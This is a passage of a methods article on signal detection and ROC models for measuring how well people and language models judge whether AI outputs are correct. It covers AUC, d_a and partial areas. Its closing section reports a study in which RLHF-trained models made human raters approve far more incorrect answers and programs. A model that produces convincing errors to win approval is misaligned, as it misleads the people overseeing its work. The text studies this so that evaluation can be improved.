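Radiologists search for signs of disease much as bug hunters search for bugs. Donald Dorfman and Kevin Berbaum proposed the contaminated binormal model in 2000, partly because the ordinary unequal-variance fit can dip below the diagonal. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating data* cites a rule of thumb that the dip is noticeable if the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations is between −2 and 2.

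The contaminated model assumes that the disease is visible in only some of the diseased cases, and that the remaining diseased cases look exactly like healthy ones. If v is the chance that an incorrect output has a visible flaw, the equivalent for raters is

F = vΦ(−k) + (1 − v)Φ(μ − k)

H = Φ(μ − k)

F can never exceed H in this model, so the curve has no dip. A visible flaw lowers the impression by μ on average but needn't be conclusive. The more important difference is that raters have no evidence at all about the errors they miss. If 30% of errors are visible, the area therefore can't exceed 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, however glaring the visible ones are. In the mixture model with r = 0.3, the area was 0.83.

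| Model | Detectable class in its own field | Equivalent for raters | Evidence about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-high-threshold | Old and new items | Correct and incorrect outputs | None |
| Dual-process | Old items | Correct outputs, if raters look for confirmation | Graded |
| Error-detection mixture | None; the dual-process model reversed | Incorrect outputs | Graded |
| Contaminated binormal | Diseased cases | Incorrect outputs | None |

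Onyper and colleagues propose a more general model. Recollection still succeeds or fails, but success adds a variable amount of strength instead of guaranteeing the top rating. With 40% of items recollected, the model closely matches the unequal-variance model when the average boost is 1.5 standard deviations, and the dual-process model when it is 4. It fitted better than either in two experiments with words and travel scenes. For raters checking code outputs, it would allow finds to range from a suspicious line to a reproducible crash, which seems closer to real code review than a strict division into proof and impression.

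### Experiments that compare thresholds with graded evidence

Memory researchers have argued for decades about whether recognition rests on graded evidence or on a few discrete states. Rating curves can bend for reasons unrelated to memory, so some researchers returned to yes/no answers and directly changed how readily people called a word old. Bröder and Schütz (2009) varied the share of old words in the test from 10% to 90% and found straight ROC curves in three experiments. Dube and Rotello (2012) objected that most of the older yes/no curves in Bröder and Schütz's accompanying review had only two points, which can't reveal a bend. In their own experiments, Dube and Rotello misled people about the share of old words instead of changing it, and the unequal-variance model generally fitted the results better than a discrete-state model did.

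A later reanalysis penalised each model for its ability to fit any data. The simplest two-high-threshold model, with p equal to q, best described the data of 48% of the 186 people from these and similar experiments. Many of those data sets could barely distinguish between the models, but among the 49 that none of the simplest models described best, a two-high-threshold model was best for 67%. No model was clearly best for data pooled over people.

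Other experiments vary the difficulty of the items. In a threshold model, more study makes a word more likely to be detected but doesn't change how people respond once they have detected it or failed to. The ratings at each level of difficulty should therefore mix the same two patterns in different proportions. Province and Rouder (2012), in *Evidence for discrete-state processing in recognition memory*, tested this by having people choose between two words and rate their confidence. The threshold model described the results better than a signal detection model. A replication with the same kind of task again supported the threshold model, for response times as well as ratings.

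Kellen and Klauer devised a test of this kind that needs even fewer assumptions. According to a University of Basel summary, the test uses only people's confidence about studied words they failed to recognise, and the results favoured discrete states.

The same logic applies to incorrect outputs that raters approve. Suppose a study includes subtle errors and obvious ones, which look one standard deviation worse on average. If the evidence is graded, raters might approve an output that looks at least 0.5 standard deviations better than the average subtle error, and do so confidently at 1.5. Then 22% of approvals of subtle errors will be confident, but only 9% of approvals of obvious errors. If raters approve incorrect outputs only by guessing, the two percentages will be equal, although raters will approve fewer of the obvious errors.

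Fast mistakes provide evidence against the two-high-threshold model. The model treats all mistakes as guesses, so how quickly people misjudge a word should not predict how well they do when tested on it again. Starns, Dubé and Frelinger (2018) tested people on single words, then paired each misjudged word with another and asked which of the two was old. People did worse on these pairs if the original mistake had been fast, as if they had relied on misleading memories rather than guessed.

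Klauer and others suspected that people were using their earlier hesitation as a clue, so supporters of both views ran a joint experiment. Voormann, Rothe-Wulf and colleagues (2021), in *Does speed of recognition predict two-alternative forced-choice performance?*, tested about 130 people in each of two conditions. One repeated the original procedure, and the other removed the hints that each pair contained an earlier mistake. Supporters of the threshold view expected that, without the hints, people would no longer choose more accurately after slow mistakes than after fast ones, but they still did. People chose correctly 63% and 62% of the time in the two conditions after fast mistakes, and 68% of the time in both conditions after slow ones.

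Voormann and colleagues point out that this result can be explained both by graded evidence and by a threshold model in which people sometimes "detect" the wrong thing. Raters surely do this at times, as when they misread the specification and find a bug that isn't there. If a rater falsely detects an error in a correct output with probability e, H becomes (1 − e)Φ(μ − k), and even a very lenient rater will not approve every correct output. With r = 0.3 and μ = 1, raising e from 0 to 0.05 lowers the area under the curve from 0.83 to 0.80.

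Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) defended graded evidence more broadly in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*. They derived testable consequences from five properties of signal detection models and ran an experiment for each, rather than comparing overall fit. One property is that likelihood ratios are monotonic, meaning that stronger evidence always makes it more probable that an item is old. Another is the absence of a threshold. They concluded that the results give signal detection models of recognition "a strong empirical foundation". Kellen, the lead author, had earlier published several of the results in favour of thresholds.

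The conflict may arise partly because the answer depends on the task. McAdoo, Key and Gronlund, in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, found signs of graded evidence when the new items were similar to the studied ones. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* reports strong support for discrete states when people judged pairs of words, but suggests that the task may lead people to turn an underlying graded signal into all-or-none states. Given these results, it would be unwise to assume that conclusions from memory research apply to people who check programs or facts. The results also suggest that different models might be needed for the same raters when they judge different kinds of output.

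### Limits of what the curve's shape can reveal

Even with good data from one rating task, researchers often can't tell which model is correct. In *Recognition Memory ROCs and the Dual-Process Signal-Detection Model*, Yonelinas (1999) fitted two models to the average curves from four experiments. The unequal-variance model explained 99.97% of the variance and the dual-process model explained 99.91%. The models differ mainly in a slight bend in the curve when it is plotted in z-scores, and careless answers can remove that bend. Yonelinas cites work by Ratcliff, McKoon and Tindall in which as few as 5% random responses were enough to bend a straight line the other way.

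The mixture example shows how this could hide detection. Its slope in z-scores is 2.3 between criteria of −0.5 and −1.5. If these criteria are the two most lenient cut-offs and 5% of ratings are random, spread evenly over five levels, the slope falls to 1.7. The mixture model differs most from a straight line at the lenient end, and a few careless ratings also matter most there, since almost no correct output should be there.

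Ratcliff and Starns proposed a model in 2009 that accounts for both confidence and response times. In their model, a person chooses a confidence level once the evidence for it reaches a threshold, and each level has its own threshold. The shape and slope of the zROC then depend on how people set these thresholds as well as on the distributions of evidence, so a slope other than 1 need not mean unequal variances. Two raters with the same impressions could produce differently shaped curves because one needs less evidence to say "certain". Malmberg and Xu, in *The influence of averaging and noisy decision strategies on the recognition memory ROC*, likewise found that averaging over people and inconsistent decisions can change the curve's shape.

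A large number of extreme ratings does not prove detection either. Brady, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Stimuli and Tests Generate Variable Confidence*, challenge the common practice of treating many high-confidence answers as a sign of all-or-none recollection. A few very bad programs in a set of outputs would also receive the lowest rating, without any separate detection process.

A blinded study made it clearer how much these choices matter in practice. In *Assessing Theoretical Conclusions With Blinded Inference to Investigate a Potential Inference Crisis*, Starns, Cataldo and colleagues (2019) collected recognition data from 459 people and assembled the data into seven small experiments with two conditions each. The conditions differed only in a factor that affects sensitivity in two experiments, only in a factor that affects leniency in two, in both factors in two, and in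 neither in one. Starns and colleagues sent the data to published memory researchers without telling them how the conditions differed. The researchers could use any method and had to state the probability of each of the four possibilities.

Starns and colleagues found that the experts disagreed substantially about the same data, and that many made more errors than chance variation in the data could explain. According to *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*, only slightly more than half of them reliably reached correct conclusions. Several did very well, so the task was feasible. A developer faces the same question after training a model on approval, and a finding about that training deserves little trust if it appears under only one model of the ratings.

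### Choosing a model for a study of raters

A researcher can start by fitting the candidate models to the same ratings and comparing their fit, with a penalty for each parameter. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 to −2 log L, where L is the likelihood, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the number of ratings. The researcher then chooses the model with the lowest total.

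These penalties don't help with the most interesting comparison, between the unequal-variance model and the mixture model. The first has μ, σ and the criteria, and the second has μ, r and the same number of criteria, so both get the same penalty. But models with equally many parameters can differ in how many patterns they can fit. In yes/no data, the unequal-variance model is more flexible than the models it is usually compared with, so it can achieve a better fit just by fitting noise.

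The two-high-threshold model has the opposite problem with ratings, because it can have too many parameters to be tested on a single table. A six-level table contains ten free rates. The model needs p, q and five parameters for how guesses are distributed over the levels. If detected outputs can fall on any of the three levels on the correct side, they add two parameters for each class. The total is then 11, and no single table could reject the model. Including two kinds of error that differ in difficulty helps, because the second kind adds five rates but only one detection probability. With 15 rates and 12 parameters, the test has three degrees of freedom.

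Before trusting the comparison, the researcher should test it on simulated data by generating perhaps 1,000 artificial data sets from each fitted model, with the same number of raters, outputs and levels as in the real study, and fitting all the models to each set. If the model that produced the data comes out best only 60% of the time, coming out best in the real data is weak evidence for a model.

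Such a test would barely favour the mixture model in the example, even though it is the true model. With 200 outputs of each kind and criteria at 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the mixture model would fit better than the unequal-variance model by less than 1 point of G² on average. More levels at the low end of the scale, to separate "probably incorrect" from "certainly incorrect", would put more points where the curves diverge, but the difference is small even there. At an F of 0.65, the mixture model predicts that about one correct output in 200 falls below the cut-off, compared with about four for the straight line.

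Researchers who study model outputs can ask raters to show the error they found and then check it, for example by running a program on an input that supposedly breaks it. Memory researchers can't inspect a recollection this way. Radiologists use the same idea in free-response ROC studies, where readers mark and rate each suspicious spot on an image. A mark counts as a find only if it is close enough to a real lesion, so a reader gets no credit for calling a diseased patient diseased because of a harmless shadow. The resulting curve plots the share of lesions found against the number of false marks per image.

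For programs, the best evidence that a rater has found an error is a failing input, since the researcher can compare the program's output with that of a correct solution. Raters who write their own tests, as they could in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, may already produce this evidence. Asking only for the faulty line gives weaker evidence, because a rater who guesses will be right one time in ten for a ten-line program. For factual answers, the rater could mark the false claim and give a source that contradicts it.

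The share of incorrect outputs with a confirmed error estimates r directly, and the share of correct outputs in which raters claim to have proved an error estimates the false-detection rate e. If the fitted curve gives an r of 0.3 but raters can demonstrate an error in only 10% of incorrect outputs, the lowest ratings must include many strong impressions that are not detections. The researcher can also leave out the incorrect outputs with confirmed errors and redraw the curve. In the example, the mixture model predicts that the remaining ratings will follow an equal-variance curve with an area of 0.76.

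Asking raters to identify the error can change how they rate. Some will search harder, and others may become reluctant to reject a program when they can't say what is wrong with it. To limit this, the researcher can ask only after the rating, and only for a random half of the outputs, without telling raters in advance which ones. Raters will still soon learn that they may be asked. Comparing their hit and false-alarm rates with those of a separate group who are never asked would show whether the question has changed how they rate.

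## What the area under the curve measures and what it misses

Researchers can calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC) without a model of the ratings, so they can use it even when they can't tell which model is right. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. It is 1 if every correct output gets a higher rating than every incorrect one, and 0.5 if the ratings carry no information about correctness.

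The AUC can also fall below 0.5. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, give the example of deceptive quiz questions, on which people tend to be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. For example, many people are wrongly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Raters would also have an AUC below 0.5 if a model's mistakes looked better to them than its correct answers.

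### Counting pairs

The 400-rating table contains 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. Each of the 75 correct outputs rated 5 outranks the 179 incorrect outputs rated 4 or lower, which gives 13,425 pairs in the right order. Each of those 75 outputs also ties with the 21 incorrect outputs rated 5. Pairs for correct outputs at the other rating levels are counted the same way.

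| Rating of the correct output | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs rated lower | Pairs in the right order | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 179 | 13,425 | 1,575 |
| 4 | 72 | 138 | 9,936 | 2,952 |
| 3 | 41 | 80 | 3,280 | 2,378 |
| 2 | 11 | 32 | 352 | 528 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 200 | | 26,993 | 7,465 |

AUC = (26,993 + ½ × 7,465) / 40,000 = 0.768

The numerator, 30,725.5, is the Mann–Whitney statistic U, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another. Dividing the U from any software that runs this test by the number of pairs therefore gives the AUC. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses the same definition of AUC, including half credit for ties, to evaluate programs that score a language model's answers.

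Joining the ROC points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives exactly the same number. If the points run from (F₀, H₀) = (0, 0) to (1, 1), the trapezoidal AUC is

AUC = Σ ½ (H_j + H_{j−1}) × (F_j − F_{j−1})

Each term is the area of a vertical strip under the curve. The strip's width is the share of incorrect outputs with a particular rating. The area of the rectangle below the height of the strip's left edge is the share of pairs in which the incorrect output has that rating and the correct output has a higher one. The area of the triangle above it is half the share of pairs in which both outputs have that rating.

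Leaving out the ties would make the rater look better. Of the 32,535 untied pairs, 83% are in the right order. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which many psychologists use for confidence ratings, leaves out ties, so it tends to be too high on short scales. Higham and Higham show that gamma equals 2 × AUC − 1 when there are no ties, and recommend calculating gamma from the trapezoidal AUC.

### Choosing between two outputs

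The area also predicts a rater's performance in two-alternative forced choice, a task in which the rater sees one correct and one incorrect output and has to pick the correct one. The share of right choices equals the area under the rater's ROC curve, a result known as Green's area theorem.

*A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* includes a short proof, which carries over to raters, that the area under the curve equals the share of right choices between a correct and an incorrect output. Suppose the incorrect output in a pair has an apparent correctness of x. The rater chooses correctly if the correct output looks better than x, and the chance of that is the hit rate, H, for a criterion at x. The overall share of right choices is the average of H over all the values of x that incorrect outputs produce. As the criterion drops below x, the false-alarm rate,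 F, grows by the share of incorrect outputs at x, so the average is the sum of H times each small step in F, which is the area under the curve. The proof doesn't require normal distributions or equal variances.

Some researchers rely on the theorem to avoid running a forced-choice experiment. *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided* had observers answer on four levels from "likely no" to "likely yes" and treated the trapezoidal AUC as equivalent to percent correct in forced choice. With only four levels, the trapezoidal AUC is probably somewhat lower than the forced-choice score would have been.

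More fundamentally, people may not use the same evidence in both tasks. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, the meta-analysis discussed above, raises the question of whether confidence-rating curves match those from other methods, and cites a suggestion that asking for confidence changes the decision itself. A rater who sees two programs side by side can also compare them line by line, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

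When the outputs being judged come from models, the pairs behind an AUC usually mix outputs from different tasks. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined automatic scores for attempts at real software problems. The AUC was 0.79 for all attempts pooled, but 0.75 for pairs of attempts at the same problem. Problems that the AI systems solved more often also had higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.59, so part of the pooled AUC came from telling easy problems from hard ones. The pooled AUC suits someone who checks single answers to a variety of tasks, but someone choosing between two answers to the same question needs the AUC for pairs within tasks.

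### The area that straight lines miss

The normal model behind the 400-rating table gives a smooth curve with an area A_z of 0.783, compared with a trapezoidal AUC of 0.768. The trapezoidal AUC is smaller because it joins the observed points with straight lines, and the curve bows above those lines. About 70% of the difference lies between false-alarm rates of 0.1 and 0.6, where the points are far apart and the curve still bends considerably.

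The loss grows as the scale gets shorter. If the rater had given only a verdict, approving outputs at level 4 or higher, the curve would have a single point and an area of 0.71. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, the AUC of yes/no verdicts equals the share of verdicts that are right, so it has the same faults as percent correct.

Higham and Higham give an example in which an imaginary student predicts, on a scale from 0 to 100, which of 50 word pairs they will remember. Based on the counts in the example, the same predictions give an AUC of 0.94 when grouped into ten bands, 0.93 in five bands and 0.84 in two. Gamma, calculated without the ties, rises from 0.90 to 0.93 as the number of bands falls from ten to two. Two studies with different rating scales can therefore report different areas for equally good raters.

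Higham and Higham also ran 36 simulations, each with 100,000 people who rated 50 correct and 50 incorrect items. The trapezoidal AUC tended to be too low, but the error shrank as the scale grew from 6 to 10 to 101 levels. The estimate was poor when sensitivity was low, correct items were more variable than incorrect ones, and people were lenient. Under those conditions, the curve bows most at the strict end, where lenient people produce no points. If incorrect outputs are more variable, as seems likely when raters look for bugs, the curve bows most at the lenient end and the trapezoidal AUC misses more area for strict raters.

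### The case for AUC

Despite these faults, the AUC is much better than the average rating, which many studies still use. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows this for people who rate true and false headlines on a seven-level scale. Researchers often treat the average rating of true headlines minus that of false ones as a measure of discernment, the ability to tell them apart.

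In their calculation, true headlines seem one standard deviation more truthful than false ones on average, and only the placement of the six criteria changes. When the criteria are spread widely around the midpoint, the average ratings differ by 1.00. When all the criteria move in the strict direction, the difference is 1.18. When they are close together around the midpoint, so that most headlines get a 1 or a 7, it is 2.18. The difference in average ratings more than doubles, although the imaginary readers are no better at recognising false headlines. The AUC varies by only 0.019 across the three placements.

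Higham and colleagues point out that the range for mean differences, 1.183, is more than 62 times as large as the range for the AUC. That ratio overstates the AUC's advantage because the two measures have different scales. A difference in average ratings can be as large as 6 on a seven-level scale, while the AUC runs only from 0.5 to 1. As a share of those ranges, the mean difference varies by 20% and the AUC by 4%. The AUC still clearly does better, and the choice of measure matters in practice. Higham and colleagues trace one apparent success of a game against misinformation to the use of average ratings.

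The same calculation shows how much the trapezoidal rule underestimates the area by joining the ROC points with straight lines. With widely spread criteria, the tabulated hit and false-alarm rates give an area of about 0.743, while the area under the smooth curve is 0.760.

The AUC is also easy to calculate when one kind of output is rare. A well-trained model may make only a few mistakes on a set of questions, and raters may approve none of them. Higham and Higham point out that measures based on z-scores then depend heavily on the correction for rates of 0 and 1. The trapezoidal AUC needs no such correction, although an area based on five mistakes is still very imprecise.

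### The case against trapezoidal AUC

Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace d_a* that the trapezoidal AUC is not a valid measure of sensitivity either. They simulated 1,962 versions of a memory experiment 10,000 times each. The versions differed in the number of people (25, 50 or 100), the number of trials per condition (64, 128 or 256), the placement of the criteria and the model that produced the evidence.

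Every simulated person rated items on a six-level scale in two conditions. Each trial had the same evidence in both conditions, and only the criteria differed. As in the simulations by Rotello, Masson and Verde, a valid measure should therefore give about 5% false findings.

Trapezoidal AUC often failed this test. When the criteria moved by 0.7 standard deviations and 100 people completed 256 trials per condition, it showed a significant difference in all or nearly all of the experiments, under every model of the evidence and every placement of the criteria. The rate of significant differences was also above 5% in many designs with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. The problem remains even under a threshold model, whose ROC curve is mostly straight, because the line from (0, 0) to the strictest point cuts off the corner where the curve first runs up the left edge.

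The measure d_a stayed close to 5% in most designs with normal evidence. To calculate d_a, Levi and colleagues estimated each person's slope by regression in both conditions, averaged the two slopes, and combined the average with the hit and false-alarm rates at the middle cut-off.

But d_a failed in several situations:

- When the evidence came from a threshold model, its rate of false findings was usually above 5% and rose with the number of people.
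- When people recollected 56% of the old items outright and judged the rest on weak familiarity, the rate reached about 16% with 100 people.
- With unequal variances, 100 people and only 64 trials per condition, it reached about 10%, because few trials give a poor estimate of the slope.
- It was sometimes too high when many people had fewer than three distinct points on their curve, which mostly happened with strict criteria. Levi and colleagues had to exclude these people.

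Studies of model outputs could easily run into the last two problems. Few people will check 128 programs per training condition, and researchers would have to exclude raters who use only the ends of the scale. The failures under threshold and recollection models also matter because raters may detect some errors outright.

Averaging the slopes was harmless in the simulations, where both conditions had the same distributions, but it would be a mistake if training changes the slope. Levi and colleagues also didn't measure how often d_a misses a real change in sensitivity.

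### How both results can be right

Higham and colleagues looked at the size of the change in AUC, while Levi and colleagues counted how often a change was statistically significant. As with d′, even a very small change can be significant nearly every time if the experiments are large.

The model behind the 400-rating table lets us compare the sizes. Suppose the rater becomes more lenient and all the criteria fall by 0.7, while impressions of the outputs stay the same. The yes/no measures in the table below count ratings of 4 and 5 as approval. The criteria on the ten-level scale are half as far apart as those on the five-level scale.

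| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the smooth curve, A_z | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Trapezoidal AUC, ten levels | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Trapezoidal AUC, five levels | 0.769 | 0.752 |
| Share of right verdicts | 0.713 | 0.677 |
| d′ from the verdicts | 1.13 | 1.30 |

With five levels, greater leniency lowers the trapezoidal AUC by 0.017, about half as much as it lowers the share of right verdicts. It also raises d′ from 1.13 to 1.30, which under the equal-variance model corresponds to a rise in area from 0.787 to 0.821, about twice the size of the fall in the AUC. With ten levels, the AUC falls by only 0.007. The loss also depends on where the criteria start. If the five-level rater became stricter by 0.7 instead, the AUC would hardly change, ending at 0.767.

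A drop of 0.017 in AUC is too small to detect reliably in a single rater. With 200 outputs of each kind, the standard error of one AUC is about 0.024, and the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 0.033. Averaging over 100 such raters, each judging different outputs, reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.003. The drop is then about five standard errors, and a significance test will almost always detect it.

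In Levi and colleagues' simulations, each person met exactly the same evidence in both conditions, which cancelled out most of the sampling noise and made small differences especially easy to detect. In a study of training, raters see different outputs before and after training, so the same number of ratings would produce fewer false findings, but the average error in the AUC would be just as large.

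Whether the trapezoidal AUC is the right measure also depends on whether the researcher wants to describe the ratings or the raters' impressions. It is exact for the ratings. If a developer uses them to choose between outputs and breaks ties with a coin, the correct output wins in a share of 0.768 of the pairs in the table. But raters have information that tied ratings don't record. Under the normal model, a rater asked to choose would get about 58% of the tied pairs right. When lenient raters crowd their ratings into the top levels, more pairs are tied and the ratings become less useful, even though the raters' impressions are as good as before. The resulting drop in the trapezoidal AUC is not evidence that the outputs have become harder to judge.

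When a paper reports that two training conditions differ in AUC with p < 0.001, readers also need the size of the difference, its confidence interval and the number of rating levels. The researcher can also fit a normal model to the first condition, move its criteria by the observed change in leniency, and calculate how much that shift alone would change the trapezoidal AUC. In the example, the change in leniency could explain a fall of 0.02 but not a fall of 0.10.

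### Curves that cross

The area under the curve reduces a whole curve to one number, even when it is measured perfectly. If one set of raters has a higher curve than another at every false-alarm rate, that set is better. If the curves cross, which set is better depends on how strict the raters need to be.

Normal models with different slopes can have the same area. The table compares slopes of 1.25 and 0.8, both with an A_z of 0.78, assuming that half of all outputs are correct.

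| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, slope 1.25 | Hit rate, slope 0.8 | Approved outputs that are correct, slope 1.25 | Approved outputs that are correct, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 19% | 83% | 95% |
| 10% | 36% | 49% | 78% | 83% |
| 29% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 50% | 89% | 84% | 64% | 63% |

When raters approve 10% of incorrect outputs (a false-alarm rate of 10%), they approve 36% of correct ones if the slope is 1.25 and 49% if it is 0.8. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 29%, and at higher rates the raters with a slope of 1.25 do slightly better. The difference is largest at low false-alarm rates. At a rate of 1%, one in six approved outputs is incorrect if the slope is 1.25, and one in twenty if it is 0.8.

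The strict end matters most when developers generate many answers and keep only those that score highest. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyse two ways of doing this with an imperfect verifier, a program that scores answers for correctness. In best-of-N selection, the developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the developer keeps generating until an answer scores above a cut-off. If a share π of the model's answers to a question is correct, the accuracy of rejection sampling is

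accuracy = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

This is the share of approved answers that are correct, as in the last two columns of the table. Dorner and colleagues prove that as selection becomes stricter, both methods approach the same accuracy, which depends on π and the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. The rest of the curve, and so most of the AUC, has no effect on this limit.

Performance under light selection is therefore a poor guide to performance under strict selection. On one question from a set of school maths problems, different verifiers did about equally well when there were few answers to choose from, then diverged as the number grew. Dorner and colleagues also construct an example in which the verifier that helps more at first later helps less. With a slope of 1.25 and half of all answers correct, accuracy never gets much above 83%, however strict the selection. It starts to fall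 at extremely strict cut-offs, because incorrect answers have more variable scores and so dominate the very top of the scale.

Dorner and colleagues also connect this to reinforcement learning, where developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. As that penalty approaches zero, the best policy for the model becomes the same as rejection sampling with the same scores. A model's behaviour after heavy training on approval may therefore depend mainly on the few mistakes that raters find most convincing, which barely affect the AUC. Iyengar similarly concludes that when the top-scored answer is picked from many candidates, success depends on how often answers at the very top of the scale are correct.

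### Partial area

Researchers who care about only one part of the curve can measure the area under that part. For false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%, the largest possible partial area is 0.10, and a rater with no sensitivity gets 0.005. Of the two curves with the same A_z, the one with a slope of 1.25 has a partial area of 0.020 and the one with a slope of 0.8 has 0.035. Dividing these areas by the width of the range gives the average hit rate over that range, which is easier to interpret, here 20% and 35%.

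Because the partial area covers only the strict end of the curve, only the highest-rated incorrect outputs affect it directly. In a study with 200 incorrect outputs, a limit of 10% leaves 20 of them, so the estimate is much noisier than an estimate of the full area.

Joining the points with straight lines also causes a larger error in a partial area than in the full area. In the 400-rating table, the strictest cut-off has a false-alarm rate of 10.5%, so the trapezoidal area up to 10% depends entirely on the line from (0, 0) to that point. This area is 0.018, about a tenth less than the area under the smooth curve. If the rater's criteria fell by 0.7, the strictest cut-off would have a false-alarm rate of 29%, and the study would contain no observations in the range of interest. The researcher could still calculate a partial area from a fitted model, but the result would depend on the model's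 assumption about an unobserved part of the curve. A scale with several levels of high confidence makes this less likely.

Researchers must also fix the range before looking at the data. If two curves cross, a researcher who chooses the range afterwards can pick one that favors either curve. A good choice depends on how people will use the ratings. For example, the range could be based on the largest share of broken programs that a company is willing to let through.

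### Equal areas and different decisions

AUC by design does not depend on a rater's leniency, so it is useful for measuring sensitivity but a poor guide to what raters will do with an actual cut-off. For example, Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 language models read 189 interviews and rate each person's symptoms of depression. Varying the instructions, the answer format and the scoring produced 880 different raters. Lin compared their scores with a questionnaire that the participants had filled in themselves, on which 30% scored high enough to screen positive.

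In typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had areas under the curve (AUCs) of 0.81 and 0.80. But out of every 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom would have a positive screen, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss only one. Those counts imply false-alarm rates of about 11% for Qwen and 73% for Mistral. Their d′ values, about 1.3 and 1.2, are nearly as close as their AUCs, so the difference in decisions comes almost entirely from Mistral's greater leniency. Among all raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairs whose AUCs were within 0.02 of each other differed by a median of 28 percentage points in the share of people they flagged.

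If a study of model outputs reports only the AUC, it could miss a change in how lenient raters are. For example, training might leave the AUC at 0.80 but make raters more lenient, so that they accept more incorrect outputs. A report should therefore include the hit and false-alarm rates at the cut-off people use in practice.

Leniency is easy to adjust once the researcher has some labelled cases. Lin used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's cut-off so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. Average accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%.

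Even when raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 all had to select the same number of people, two of them still made different decisions about 18% of participants. Resetting the cut-offs couldn't remove this disagreement, because the raters ranked people differently. Two people who check programs for bugs can likewise have equal AUCs whether they miss the same bugs or different ones. A team that hopes a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed has to compare the two reviewers' ratings of each output.

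## What studies of people and models rating model outputs have reported

Researchers have collected graded ratings of model outputs from people and language models, but they have usually reduced the ratings to yes/no verdicts or a single area under the ROC curve, so no one seems to have fitted a slope for human raters yet. For some of the studies, published figures or public data are enough to reconstruct at least part of the curve.

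### Approval before and after training

Wen and colleagues compared outputs from small language models before and after RLHF. In the question-answering task, a version of Llama 2 (2023) chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder (2024) wrote Python programs, and raters had ten minutes to test each one. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, rated the answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students rated the programs. Each task had 250 questions or problems.

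Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection. They trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one that imitated people's judgments of similar answers and one that imitated users' general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task and reward | False-alarm rate | Wrong verdicts | Change in approval | Implied change in hit rate |
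|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points | about +2 points |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points | about −10 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points | about 0 |

The last column is a reconstruction, because the paper reports false-alarm rates but not hit rates. Let π be the share of outputs that are correct. The approval rate is πH + (1 − π)F, and the share of wrong verdicts is π(1 − H) + (1 − π)F. Subtracting the second from the first removes F:

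approval − wrong verdicts = π(2H − 1)

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, so the change in H is roughly the change in this difference divided by 2π. The table uses a π of about 0.5 for the questions and 0.35 for the programs. The values come from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study.

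After training, raters approved many more incorrect outputs but hardly any more of the correct ones. A drop in sensitivity is a more likely explanation than greater leniency alone. Based on the figures, H for the programs was about 65% before training, and an equal-variance model predicts that it would have risen to about 81% if raters had only become more lenient. This estimate is rough, since the change in H has a standard error of about 7 points even if all the ratings are independent.

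Raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained with the task-specific reward, which is worse than random guessing. They must have approved a larger share of the incorrect answers than of the correct ones, so this result falls below the diagonal of the ROC graph.

Wen and colleagues plotted the confidence ratings only for incorrect outputs. The plots therefore give four false-alarm rates but not the four matching hit rates needed to draw an ROC curve. On the questions, raters gave more incorrect answers a 100% rating after the model was trained. On the programs, the increase was mostly in 75% ratings, so the false-alarm rate would have risen less if only a 100% rating had counted as approval.

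Wen and colleagues released their code, but their paper doesn't mention releasing the individual ratings. Nobody seems to have drawn the confidence-rating ROC curves.

The choice of raters also affects what a curve would mean. Wen and colleagues started with 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, especially those who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. The remaining raters are probably less lenient, and less varied in their leniency, than the people who rate chatbot replies for companies.

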